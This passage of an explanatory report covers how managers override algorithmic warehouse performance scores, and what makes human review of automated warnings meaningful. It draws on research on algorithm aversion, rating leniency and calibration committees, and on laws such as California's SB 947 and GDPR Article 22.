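The managers rated a hypothetical employee, so they only had to imagine a damaged relationship. They may be more reluctant to give a low rating to a real employee, who can argue or resign and whom they may see at the next shift. They also had no private information about the employee. In a warehouse, a low score is more likely than a high one to come from a broken scanner or an unrecorded training session, so part of the gap between 60% and 42% might be justified there. The experiment cannot distinguish managers who are protecting a friend from managers who know that the data are wrong.

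Greater use of an algorithm also does not mean more accurate ratings. A manager who can change the weights can choose ones that raise the score, and then accept the result. The percentages are rough, too. Two recommendations and three levels of control make six groups, each with about 40 managers if equal in size, so any one figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

### Small permitted changes

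Forecasting experiments had given more encouraging results for changes to the final figure. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not alter its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts completely.

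A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the limit:

| Largest permitted change | Chose the model | Average change among those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People found a tiny amount of control almost as attractive as a larger amount, and they used only about half of what they had. They also forecast better than people who had no control, because more of them relied on a model that was usually more accurate than they were.

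The result has held up fairly well. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. They found that 73.9% of participants chose the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, compared with 51.1% when it was fixed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the effect and reported difficulty reproducing it.

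A small adjustment might win people over in forecasting but not in appraisal. The forecasters earned more if they were accurate and had no relationship with the students. If they distrusted a forecast, they could move it a little and feel safer. But a manager who dreads telling an employee that her work is poor still has to tell her after adding two points to her score.

The evidence that weights work better is less consistent. Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants charts of how each factor affected the model's predictions. With the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% without them, a difference that chance could explain. People may learn more from changing a calculation than from seeing it charted, which would fit Lin and colleagues' account. But Cheng and Chouldechova found that letting people change the model's inputs did not make them more willing to use it, although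 letting them choose the type of algorithm did. An employer that lets managers try different weights is therefore relying largely on one experiment. A cautious employer would have them do this on a practice copy of the data, so that they learn how the score works without changing anybody's result.

A small allowance on the final score would not help the warehouse much. If a manager may add up to two points without giving a reason, the threshold is in effect 83% for people he likes and 85% for everyone else. The picker with the broken scanner, whose score should be 4.3 points higher, would also still get a warning.

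### The override record

A reviewer who has never met the picker should be able to work out from the record what changed and why. Here is a completed entry for the two-hour scanner fault, assuming this time that she had no paper list and picked nothing while she waited for a replacement:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Worker and period | Picker 3114, 9–13 March 2026 |
| Original score | 82.0% (3,280 units, 40 hours) |
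| New score | 86.3% (3,280 units, 38 hours) |
| Change made | Logged picking time reduced by 2 hours |
| Reason code | C1: equipment fault |
| Evidence seen | Repair ticket 5518; no scans from the device between 13:10 and 15:10 on 11 March; replacement issued at 15:10 |
| Decider | Shift manager 207 |
| Date of decision | 16 March 2026 |
| Expiry | None, because the correction is permanent |
| Did the worker ask? | Yes, on 11 March at 13:15 |
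| Effect | Written warning cancelled; new score used for all purposes |

The original score has to stay in the record. If the software overwrites 82.0% with 86.3%, nobody can tell later how large the change was or whether the arithmetic was right. For the same reason, a manager who finds a mistake should add a new entry and leave the old one in place.

Reason codes should separate corrective overrides from excusing ones, for example by starting one group with C and the other with E. Each code needs a short definition so that different managers file the same fault under the same code. The list also needs an "other" category with a compulsory explanation, because without one, managers who can't find a suitable code will choose a wrong one. If "other" becomes common, the employer should read the explanations and add the missing codes.

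Under "Evidence seen", the manager should record what he looked at himself. A repair ticket number is more useful than "scanner fault", which only repeats the reason, because someone else can look the ticket up. If he relied on the picker's word, he should record that, so that a reviewer doesn't assume he saw a repair ticket. The picker's word may still be a good basis for the decision.

An expiry date matters most for an excusing override. The entry for a bereaved picker might read "no warnings for scores from 9 to 29 March", with the original and new scores both 82%. When the period ends, the software can resume warnings without anyone having to remember to turn them back on. The second-to-last field records whether the worker asked for the override, because a manager may notice a friend's broken scanner at once but help other workers only after they complain.

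### Refused requests and untouched flags

A log that contains only overrides leaves out most of the manager's decisions. Suppose he approved six of the night shift's eight requests and six of the day shift's 30. Such a log would show six approvals for each shift but not the difference in refusals. The refusals also need reasons and evidence, so that a picker who appeals can point to a repair ticket the manager overlooked. Amazon's warnings at JFK8 partly met this need by including the worker's explanation.

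A manager can hide a refusal by never recording the worker's request, particularly if the worker made it in conversation. Workers should therefore be able to enter requests themselves and receive a dated copy.

The log should also include flags that nobody challenged, because an enforced warning might mean either that the manager examined the scans and agreed with the score or that he never opened them. The software can create the entry when it raises the flag and record when the manager opened the data. The manager then records a change or a decision not to make one, and briefly notes what he checked. The employer needs these entries to calculate an override rate from a complete count of flags, and to sample enforced warnings when it tests for errors or unequal treatment.

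### Health and family details

The reason for an excusing override, unlike the record of a scanner fault, is often sensitive. The main log needs only a general code such as "E1: personal circumstances", the override's dates and effect, and the approver's name. If a personnel officer handled the request, any details belong in a separate file, and the manager needs only the dates. The picker's colleagues, the shift planners and the software supplier do not even need to know that she asked. An auditor can usually work from the code and open the separate file only for cases in a sample or under appeal.

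Looking at a document without copying it is often enough. If an officer sees a funeral notice and writes "notice seen, 12 March", the employer has evidence that somebody checked and no copy in its files that could later leak.

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to keep medical information they obtain through enquiries and examinations in separate, confidential files. Employers may tell a manager about necessary restrictions or accommodations, such as a limit on walking. A 2008 law against genetic discrimination treats relatives' medical history similarly, so a written note about a child's illness does not belong in the ordinary personnel file.

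The protection has a gap that affects conversations about flags. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), an employer had emailed a worker to ask why he was absent, and he replied that he had a severe migraine. The Seventh Circuit held that the confidentiality rule did not cover his answer, because the employer had asked a general question without knowing that he was ill. A manager who asks a picker why she was slow asks much the same question. A careful employer would keep her answer confidential whether or not the law requires it.

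The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category that employers may use only on limited grounds, such as carrying out duties under employment law. In the bereaved picker's request, the death is ordinary personal data about her, but her remark about not sleeping is health data. The manager could enter only "bereavement" or "personal circumstances" in the log. She also has a right to a copy of the data her employer holds about her, which usually includes managers' notes, so the manager should write nothing he would be unwilling to show her.

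### How long to keep the record

American rules mostly set minimum periods, whereas European data protection law mainly limits how long an employer may keep personal data.

| Rule | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US federal discrimination rules, private employers | Personnel records, including requests for accommodation | At least one year from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
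| US Family and Medical Leave Act | Records of leave | At least three years |
| California's civil rights regulations | Personnel records and data from automated decision systems | At least four years |
| New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act | Quotas and data on each worker's speed | Throughout employment; the last six months' records for three years after she leaves |
| GDPR | All personal data | No longer than the purpose requires |
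| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs that the system creates automatically | At least six months, once the duty applies |

The federal one-year retention period for a dismissed employee's records runs from the date of dismissal. If someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over, whatever its usual schedule.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so a European employer has to justify its own. It could start from the last date on which the record might matter. If a warning counts against a worker for 12 months, the employer needs the record for that year and for as long afterwards as she could bring a claim. The details of her bereavement may stop being useful much sooner, perhaps when the period for an internal appeal ends. The employer can then delete them and keep the code and dates.

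An employer may have to delete raw scans quickly, as the French ruling on Amazon showed, so a picker might appeal against a warning after her employer has deleted the data behind it. The manager should copy the relevant data into the entry when he makes his decision. For the scanner fault, that means the two hours without scans on 11 March and the weekly totals. He should do the same when he refuses a request, because the picker will need those scans if she appeals.

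## How managers use the power in practice

Before giving managers discretion to override scores, an employer needs to know how managers usually use it. Researchers have rarely observed managers overriding software, so most of the evidence comes from studies of bonuses and of ordinary performance ratings, in which a manager judges somebody's work on a scale such as 1 to 5.

### A factory that overruled its own ranking

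The closest real case to the invented warehouse is a Chinese manufacturer that Cai, Gallani and Shin (2019) followed for 25 months in *Compensation Interdependence and Performance Consequences of Managerial Discretion*. Each month the company scored its 11 departments against targets they had helped set, and published the results. By default, members of the top-scoring department got a bonus of about 12% of an average monthly salary, and members of the bottom one lost about the same amount. Top executives could pick other departments instead, and no company rule limited their reasons. They used this power for about half of the bonuses and deductions. In interviews they mentioned attitude, morale and events outside a department's control.

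Cai and colleagues estimated how each decision affected the department's score in the following month. A score of 100 means the department met all its targets.

| What the executives did | Change in the department's next score |
|---|---|
| Gave it a bonus although it had not ranked first | +15.9 |
| Cut its pay although it had not ranked last | −11.3 |
| Spared it the pay cut although it had ranked last | +11.5 |
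| Passed it over for the bonus although it had ranked first | −12.8 |

The executives may have known things that the scores missed. If a department came last because a machine broke down, its score would recover whether or not an executive spared it the pay cut. People may also have worked harder because they felt favoured, or less hard because they felt cheated. Cai and colleagues believe that both explanations apply. Better information alone would not explain why the effects of escaping a cut or missing a bonus lasted, while the effects of an actual bonus or cut vanished or reversed after another month. In an online experiment with a similar pay scheme, discretionary bonuses motivated the people who received them and demotivated those who had expected one but did not get it.

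The table rests on only 24 bonuses and 30 deductions. Scores were also volatile, with monthly changes that had a standard deviation of 16 points. Still, the third row is evidence against the fear that people work less hard whenever a manager lets them off.

### Generosity when pay is at stake

Kusterer and Sliwka measured how much ratings rise when money depends on them. They paid 780 people to type out text from distorted images, and paired each with someone who acted as a supervisor. The supervisor saw the worker's results on one page out of ten, or on four pages in some groups, and estimated the percentage of all the images that the worker had typed correctly. These are the results for supervisors who saw one page, with 130 pairs in each group:

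| Worker's pay depends on the rating | Supervisor earns more for accuracy | Average rating | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 43.2 | 42.6 |
| No | Yes | 42.6 | 42.4 |
| Yes | No | 51.5 | 42.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 46.7 | 42.4 |

When the worker's pay did not depend on the rating, supervisors' ratings were about right on average. When each point earned the worker two cents, supervisors added almost nine points to the ratings of strangers they would never meet. Paying supervisors for accuracy removed about two-thirds of that increase, even though a rating ten points too high cost the supervisor only four cents and gave the worker 20.

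More information did much less to reduce leniency. Supervisors who saw four pages gave ratings that tracked the worker's real performance more closely, but without accuracy pay those ratings still averaged 50.4. A fuller dashboard may therefore help managers tell pickers apart without making them stricter.

Supervisors who gave away more money in a separate task spent 28% longer on the rating and made smaller errors. When the worker's pay was at stake, they were no more lenient than selfish supervisors, so some leniency may be a way to avoid the effort of judging properly. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) add in a revised version of the paper, *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, that ratings are less informative about true performance when they determine pay.

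An employer would struggle to copy the accuracy payments because the researchers knew the right answer. A warehouse operator usually doesn't, unless something like a repair log shows what happened.

### Familiar faces and generous managers

A shift manager knows the people he judges, which may affect his ratings. Kusterer and Sliwka cite a 2013 study by Breuer and colleagues, in which supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had worked with for longer, even when objective performance was the same. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a similar pattern under a forced distribution, a system that limits how many people can get each rating. Supervisors there also gave lower ratings to subordinates whose age differed more from their own. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* reports laboratory experiments in which managers' ratings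 favoured employees they had hired.

Some of this may reflect knowledge rather than favouritism, since a manager who has worked beside someone for years has seen more of her unrecorded work. The ratings under the forced distribution did predict later promotions and performance. But *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* (Bol, 2011) found that managers were more lenient when they had strong relationships with employees and when information was harder to gather. A busy manager may go by how much he likes a picker if checking her story means searching through logs for an hour.

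Some managers also rate everyone more generously than others do. In *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017) used records from 2004 to 2014 at a Scandinavian service company with about 13,000 employees. Many employees changed supervisors, so the researchers could compare the ratings that different supervisors gave the same person. Moving to a supervisor who rated one standard deviation higher raised an employee's rating by about 30%. They wrote in a 2020 summary, *Your supervisor's personality impacts you forever*, that this could easily turn a 3 into a 4. Spending a year under a supervisor at the 90th percentile of generosity, rather than the 10th, increased an employee's later earnings at the company by the equivalent of 6% to 12% of a year's salary.

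Supervisors who gave higher ratings had teams that did better on objective measures. These supervisors also earned more, and their staff were more satisfied with them. Frederiksen and colleagues conclude that the differences in ratings came mainly from differences in management skill. They warn that forcing every supervisor to grade on the same curve could make it harder for good supervisors to manage their teams.

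That defence is weaker for a manager who overrides many flags. If he trains his pickers well, they pick faster, the software records their speed, and fewer flags reach him. His skill doesn't explain why he overrides 40% of the flags that do reach him when a colleague overrides 10%. Older scanners or a harder mix of aisles might explain it, so the employer should compare how the two managers treat similar flags before calling either one lenient.

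### Forgiving bad luck and ignoring good luck

In an experiment with written scenarios, Bol and Smith (2011) found that supervisors raised their own ratings of an employee when bad luck had hurt her objective results, but did not lower them when good luck had helped. Cai and colleagues note that one employee's pay in the experiment did not depend on another's.

This habit can inflate scores even if every correction is accurate. Suppose faulty scanners take five points off half of the pickers' scores and add five to the other half. If the manager corrects all the low scores and none of the high ones, the average will be 2.5 points too high. That may not matter much if warnings are based on a fixed threshold. But if the warehouse warns its slowest 5%, a picker with an accurate score may rank below a slower colleague whose inflated score was never corrected, and get the warning instead.

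Software that flags only low scores would produce the same pattern even with an impartial manager.

Bol and Smith also found that knowing an objective score influenced supervisors' opinions of unrelated work. A manager who has just seen that a picker scored 82% may think less of how she trained a recruit, although her picking speed has no bearing on her training. His private information is then less independent of the score than it seems.

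### Why managers hold back

Managers can also be too reluctant to adjust. *Managers' Discretionary Adjustments* (Bol, Hecht and Smith, 2015) describes an experiment in which managers decided whether to adjust one employee's bonus after an event outside his control had hurt his results. The researchers varied how likely such events were to recur, and whether each bonus was separate or came from a shared pool.

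Managers were less willing to adjust the bonus when the event was likely to recur, because they wanted to avoid setting a precedent so that employees would adapt to the new conditions. They were also less willing when colleagues shared a bonus pool, whether or not the event was likely to recur, because they didn't want to demotivate employees the event had not affected. Managers' general attitudes to pay also influenced the decision, so two managers could treat the same event differently.

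Managers may not use their discretion where the score is least reliable. Suppose that a conveyor stops twice a year in one warehouse and twice a week in another. In the first, correcting the affected scores is a rare favour that causes the manager little trouble. In the second, each correction invites another request a few days later, and the manager may start telling pickers to plan around the stoppages. The second warehouse has many more wrong scores, but its manager may correct a smaller share of them. If the warehouse also pays bonuses from a fixed pot, every correction costs somebody else money, which gives the manager another reason to refuse. Its override rate could be as low as that of a warehouse with an excellent metric.

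Refusing is reasonable if the picker can do something about the problem, such as charging her scanner before a shift. According to *Discussion of "Managers' discretionary adjustments"* (2015), a commentary in the same journal issue, the events in the experiment were like this because employees could have limited the damage with some inventive effort. A picker can't repair a conveyor, so managers might be more willing to help her. But they may also misjudge how much she could have done. In four experiments, Gay, Jackson and colleagues found that superiors thought bad results were more controllable than subordinates did, even when the actual control was the same.

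Anderson, Dekker and colleagues (2020), in *When one size does not fit all*, studied a retail chain that paid all its store managers by one formula, which combined sales figures with a rating from the district manager. The company intended the rating to cover matters that sales figures miss, such as the appearance of the store. After allowing for ability and performance, the researchers found that district managers also gave higher ratings to store managers whose sales were more erratic or whose targets were harder to reach. The district managers seem to have been compensating people for an unreliable measure, which the company had not asked them to do.

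District managers had a motive to be fair, because the company judged them partly on how well their store managers performed. They could also make the adjustment quietly, inside a rating meant to measure something else, so it set no obvious precedent. An employer should not hide adjustments this way, because anyone at head office who used the ratings to find untidy stores would have been misled.

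### What rating committees correct and distort

Many employers use a calibration committee to even out differences in how managers rate employees. Its members compare managers' proposed ratings and change any that look too high or too low. The practice was already common in 2011, when 54% of human resources professionals in a poll said their organisation held formal calibration sessions (Hastings, 2011, *Survey*).

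Demeré, Sedatole and Woods (2019), in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, studied calibration committees at a large multinational. The committees changed about a quarter of the ratings. About 80% of the changes were downward, according to the researchers' article in Strategic Finance, *Employee Appraisals and the Calibration Process*. The committees tended to lower ratings from generous supervisors and raise those from strict ones, and supervisors generally moved towards the committees' standard afterwards. Committees were less likely to change a rating when the employee was several levels below them, where the supervisor's knowledge mattered more.

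Ratings became more consistent across supervisors, but they bunched more closely around the middle, which made the best employees harder to identify. The greater consistency does not prove that the ratings were accurate, because these were knowledge workers whose output was hard to measure, and a committee could not easily tell a lenient supervisor from one with an excellent team. If generous raters are often better managers, as in the Scandinavian company, lowering the ratings they give may penalise employees who earned them.

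A committee can go further and count inflated ratings against the supervisor who gave them. Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020), in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, examined 952 supervisors at a professional services firm between 2010 and 2012. Each year the committee settled the ratings of junior staff with their supervisors present. The supervisors then left, and the remaining members rated the supervisors.

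A supervisor was 13% more likely to be rated 3 or less out of 5 herself if the committee had cut her proposed ratings by more than average, and 37% more likely if she had submitted formal ratings only for her best people. The firm also seemed to reward supervisors for distinguishing between good and weak performers. A supervisor at the upper quartile for the spread of her ratings was about 28% more likely to be promoted than one at the lower quartile.

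Grabner and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as a punishment for inflation. This is plausible, because they controlled for each supervisor's past rating, project results and revenue. But a committee's existing poor opinion of a supervisor might explain both why it distrusted the ratings she gave and why it rated her low. Rewarding a wide spread is also risky when supervisors typically have only three subordinates, as they did at this firm, because three people can easily do equally good work.

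Persuasive supervisors can weaken a committee's review of their ratings. In *Calibration in the Performance Evaluation Process*, Bol, De Aguiar and Lill (2025) studied 737 employees and 114 supervisors at a company in Brazil. Supervisors were strategic about what they told the committee, which left it with less information than it should have had. The committee changed fewer ratings from supervisors who could more easily avoid scrutiny or defend their ratings, and those supervisors' employees ended up with higher ratings for the same performance. In an earlier version, *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings*, Bol, de Aguiar and Lill (2019) warned employers not to overestimate the accuracy of adjusted ratings when deciding on promotions.

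Supervisors may also rate more leniently when they expect a committee of their peers to review the ratings. *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found some evidence of this in an online experiment. Supervisors might do this to leave room for the committee to lower the ratings.

A committee's main advantage may be that its members have seen different things. Kusterer and Sliwka describe a laboratory experiment by Ockenfels and colleagues in which group ratings clustered less than those of a single supervisor with one piece of evidence. Ratings from a single supervisor with several pieces of evidence also clustered less, so an employer might get some of the benefit of a committee by showing one manager more evidence.

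### From yearly ratings to weekly flags

None of these studies tested managers who were deciding whether to stop an automated warning. In a yearly review the manager has to give a rating, and a 4 takes no more effort than a 3. But a flagged picker gets a warning unless the manager opens the scan log, finds evidence and completes a record. Managers may therefore be less lenient with flags than with ratings, and more likely to neglect them. The managers Lin, Cheng and Humphreys studied were reluctant to use an algorithm's low ratings, which suggests that managers are still somewhat lenient when software does the scoring. It is untested how lenient they are when they must give evidence for each override.

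The fear of setting a precedent probably carries over. It could be stronger, because flags may arrive every week, and a manager who excuses a conveyor stoppage can expect the same request within days.

A committee could meet monthly to compare overrides across managers and check, for example, whether they all treated the same stoppage the same way. It could rarely do this in time for a warning due at the end of the next shift. Unlike most rating committees, it could settle many disagreements from a repair log, so persuasive managers would have less of an advantage. It would have much the same trouble as the committee in Brazil with claims that rest on a manager's word. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a committee would make overrides more accurate.

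An employer should also be careful about copying the professional services firm's apparent penalties. Supervisors there tended to get lower ratings when the committee's only changes to their proposed ratings were cuts, but not when the only changes were increases. That makes sense if supervisors are mainly tempted to inflate ratings. If a warehouse did the same, managers would be penalized for overrides that were later reversed but not for undeserved warnings, so their safest course would be to enforce every flag.

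## Who must review a score, and what makes the review real

A warehouse can require a manager to approve every warning and still leave the decisions to software. A manager who sees 82% beside a flagged picker's name, against a threshold of 85%, and clicks "approve" has rubber-stamped the warning. The researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation" in 2019. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes his warning that rules written for fully automated decisions do not apply once a person has rubber-stamped the result.

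Several laws now require a human to take part in decisions such as warnings and dismissals. How well these laws protect the picker depends on what that human can see and do.

### Why reviewers approve without looking

Suppose the software flags 60 pickers a week and the manager has two hours to review them. Comparing the scan log with the repair tickets and talking to the picker takes 15 minutes, so he can check eight flags properly. If the default is to send warnings unless he stops them, the other 52 pickers get warnings without a proper review. If no warning goes out until he has entered what he checked, those 52 flags lapse, and the employer has a reason to give him more time or raise fewer flags.

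Fear of blame also encourages managers to approve warnings. If a manager stops a warning and the picker turns out to have been idle, the override is recorded under his name. If he approves a warning that turns out to be wrong, he can say that he followed the system, though that may not satisfy a court asking who made the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system they barely control goes wrong. A manager with two minutes to review each flag is in that position, because he signed the warning but didn't choose the threshold or the scanners.

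Accountability can improve reviews if managers must answer for wrong approvals as well as wrong overrides, because they then have a reason to check the scan log. In a laboratory experiment with simulated flight tasks, people relied less blindly on an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000, *Accountability and Automation Bias*).

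Some reviewers see only the algorithm's output. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost drivers a bonus. A supervisor who receives only a list of safety violations cannot see the other car, which is visible in the footage.

### How well people monitor software

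People who can change a result may still leave the least accurate ones alone. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, gave 292 people online a prediction task and a choice between advice from an algorithm and equally accurate advice from another participant. Some had to accept the advice unchanged, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust its advice. But they were less likely to adjust the advice when it was least accurate, and being able to adjust it made their decisions less accurate.

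This result is discouraging because the usual argument for a human check is that people will catch the big errors. But it comes from a single online task, and a manager who has seen a broken scanner is better placed to catch an error than a stranger adjusting a forecast.

People can become worse at reviewing software's advice when the software is better. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each, with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, accepted its choices more readily and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the weaker AI.

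People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Checking flags is a different task, but if managers respond similarly, overrides of a good metric are harder to justify than the earlier break-even calculation suggested. When 5% of flags are wrong, a manager who catches 70% of the wrong ones can set aside up to 3.7% of the sound ones and still break even. If he catches only 40% because he has stopped expecting errors, that limit falls to 2.1%.

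Experience does not reliably prevent complacency. In their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency among both experts and novices, particularly when other tasks competed for their attention.

A more hopeful example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. This is probably because they could also judge the risk from the caller's account and the county's records.

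Ben Green (2022) doubts that lawmakers should count on such results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by citing human oversight and then blame the overseer when the algorithm fails. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. An employer could adopt the second step by testing its reviewers on flags it already knows to be right or wrong.

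### What a reviewer needs

A review is real only if the same score can lead to different outcomes. Write $d(s, x)$ for the reviewer's decision when the score is $s$ and the other facts of the case are $x$. If he sees only the score, then for any two sets of facts

$$d(s, x_1) = d(s, x_2)$$

Suppose two pickers score 82%, one because she was slow and the other because her scanner broke. A manager who sees only the scores has to treat them alike. He could be lenient and approve warnings only for scores below 80%, but that would just move the threshold.

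The reviewer needs evidence beyond the data used to calculate the score. The scan log can reveal an arithmetic mistake, but two hours without scans look the same whether the scanner broke or the picker left. A repair ticket, the rota or the picker's account can show which happened.

The manager needs the authority to act on the evidence, so his decision must be able to stop the warning rather than just go to head office as a comment. He needs enough time to review each case, which an employer can check by multiplying the number of flagged scores by the minutes each review takes. He needs to know how to interpret the score, because a manager who doesn't know that the software counts training as picking time won't ask about training. He also needs protection from reprisal if he stops warnings that his superiors wanted, and a poor appraisal can deter him as effectively as the threat of dismissal.

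The picker's own manager often has the best evidence about her week and the strongest feelings about her. A personnel officer is more detached but may know nothing about the aisle. For a minor warning, the manager's check may be enough if he records what he looked at. For a dismissal, the employer should add a second reviewer, who examines the evidence before seeing the manager's conclusion. If each of them independently catches 70% of wrong flags, together they catch

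$$1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$$

If the second reviewer only countersigns the manager's decision, the figure stays at 70%.

### California's law

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. No other American state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

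The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), sets different rules for different degrees of reliance on a score. If software sends the picker a warning that nobody has looked at, the employer has relied "solely" on the score and broken the law. If the employer relies on the score "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision. If the score is only a minor consideration, the employer does not have to corroborate the decision or give her a notice.

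The law defines neither word, so an employer has a reason to describe every score as a minor consideration. This is harder to do because, once the enforcing authority has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must demonstrate either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

To corroborate a score, the reviewer may use the same data that produced it and does not have to look any further. The text lists managers' evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews as optional sources. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written by a law firm for employers, says a manager "will need to" review these materials. That is prudent advice, but the law does not require it. A manager could divide 3,280 by 4,000, get 82% and corroborate the picker's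 score without learning that her scanner had broken.

If he does find out, the law helps her more, because an employer may not base discipline on an output that the reviewer has judged "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". The word "incomplete" could help a picker who spent three hours training a recruit, because her score leaves out that work even if every scan is correct. It doesn't help the bereaved picker, because her 82% is accurate. SB 947 therefore supports overrides that correct a score, but gives nobody a right to one that excuses an accurate score.

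An employer that relied primarily on software to make a decision about a worker must give her a separate written notice when it tells her the decision. The notice must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the software's output, and it must name a contact. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data.

The law covers any process derived from data analytics that produces a score to assist human judgement, whether or not it uses AI, but it excludes calculators and databases. An employer could argue that dividing units by hours is only a calculation, but software that also ranks and flags people seems much closer to what the legislature meant to cover.

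Each violation carries a $500 penalty. The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, but workers cannot sue, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). If a proper review takes 15 minutes of a manager's time at $40 an hour, it costs $10. An employer considering only the penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless it expected to be penalized for more than 2% of the reviews it skipped. The actual risk is greater because prosecutors and the commissioner can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the commissioner's remedies.

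Employers and unions can opt out of the law through a collective agreement. The agreement must waive it explicitly, set pay and working conditions, and provide "protection from algorithmic management". The law does not specify how much protection, so a union might secure something stronger than the statutory review, such as arbitration, or accept something weaker.

Businesses covered by California's consumer privacy law must also comply with separate rules from the state's privacy regulator by January 2027. Those rules define human involvement more strictly than SB 947 defines corroboration. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. SB 947 leaves those rules in force.

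### From the vetoed bill to the law

Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools and to its ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input. The table compares the new law with the vetoed bill (LegiScan, *SB 7*, 2025).

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before an employer uses a system | At least 30 days | None |
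| Notice after a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Not covered |
| The human's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision, if only from the system's own data |
| Output that nobody can corroborate | No rule | Employer may not use it |
| Worker's access to her data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed |

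The ban on uncorroborated output is the new law's main gain. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in June 2026 was stronger because it required an "independent investigation" by the reviewer. Legislators later deleted that phrase and let the reviewer use the system's own data. The bill also lost an appeals process, workers' right to sue and its coverage of contractors before becoming law, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026).

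### Whether a human decided at Uber

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissal clearly qualifies, but whether a first written warning does is debatable. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If an employer relies on the contract or on consent, the worker can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

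In their 2018 guidance, European data protection regulators said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR through token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The case concerned loans, but a worker could make the same argument about an employer whose managers nearly always follow a supplier's score.

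In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether humans or software had dismissed Uber drivers. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after accusing them of fraud, which ended their work. The drivers wanted to know how the software had reached its conclusions, but they were entitled to that explanation only if the decisions were automated. Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said that its software raised a fraud signal, a specialist team investigated, and two employees had to agree before a driver lost his account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

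The appeal court was not satisfied that the employees' involvement was much more than a "purely symbolic" act, because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. Later in 2023 a district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to supply all the information.

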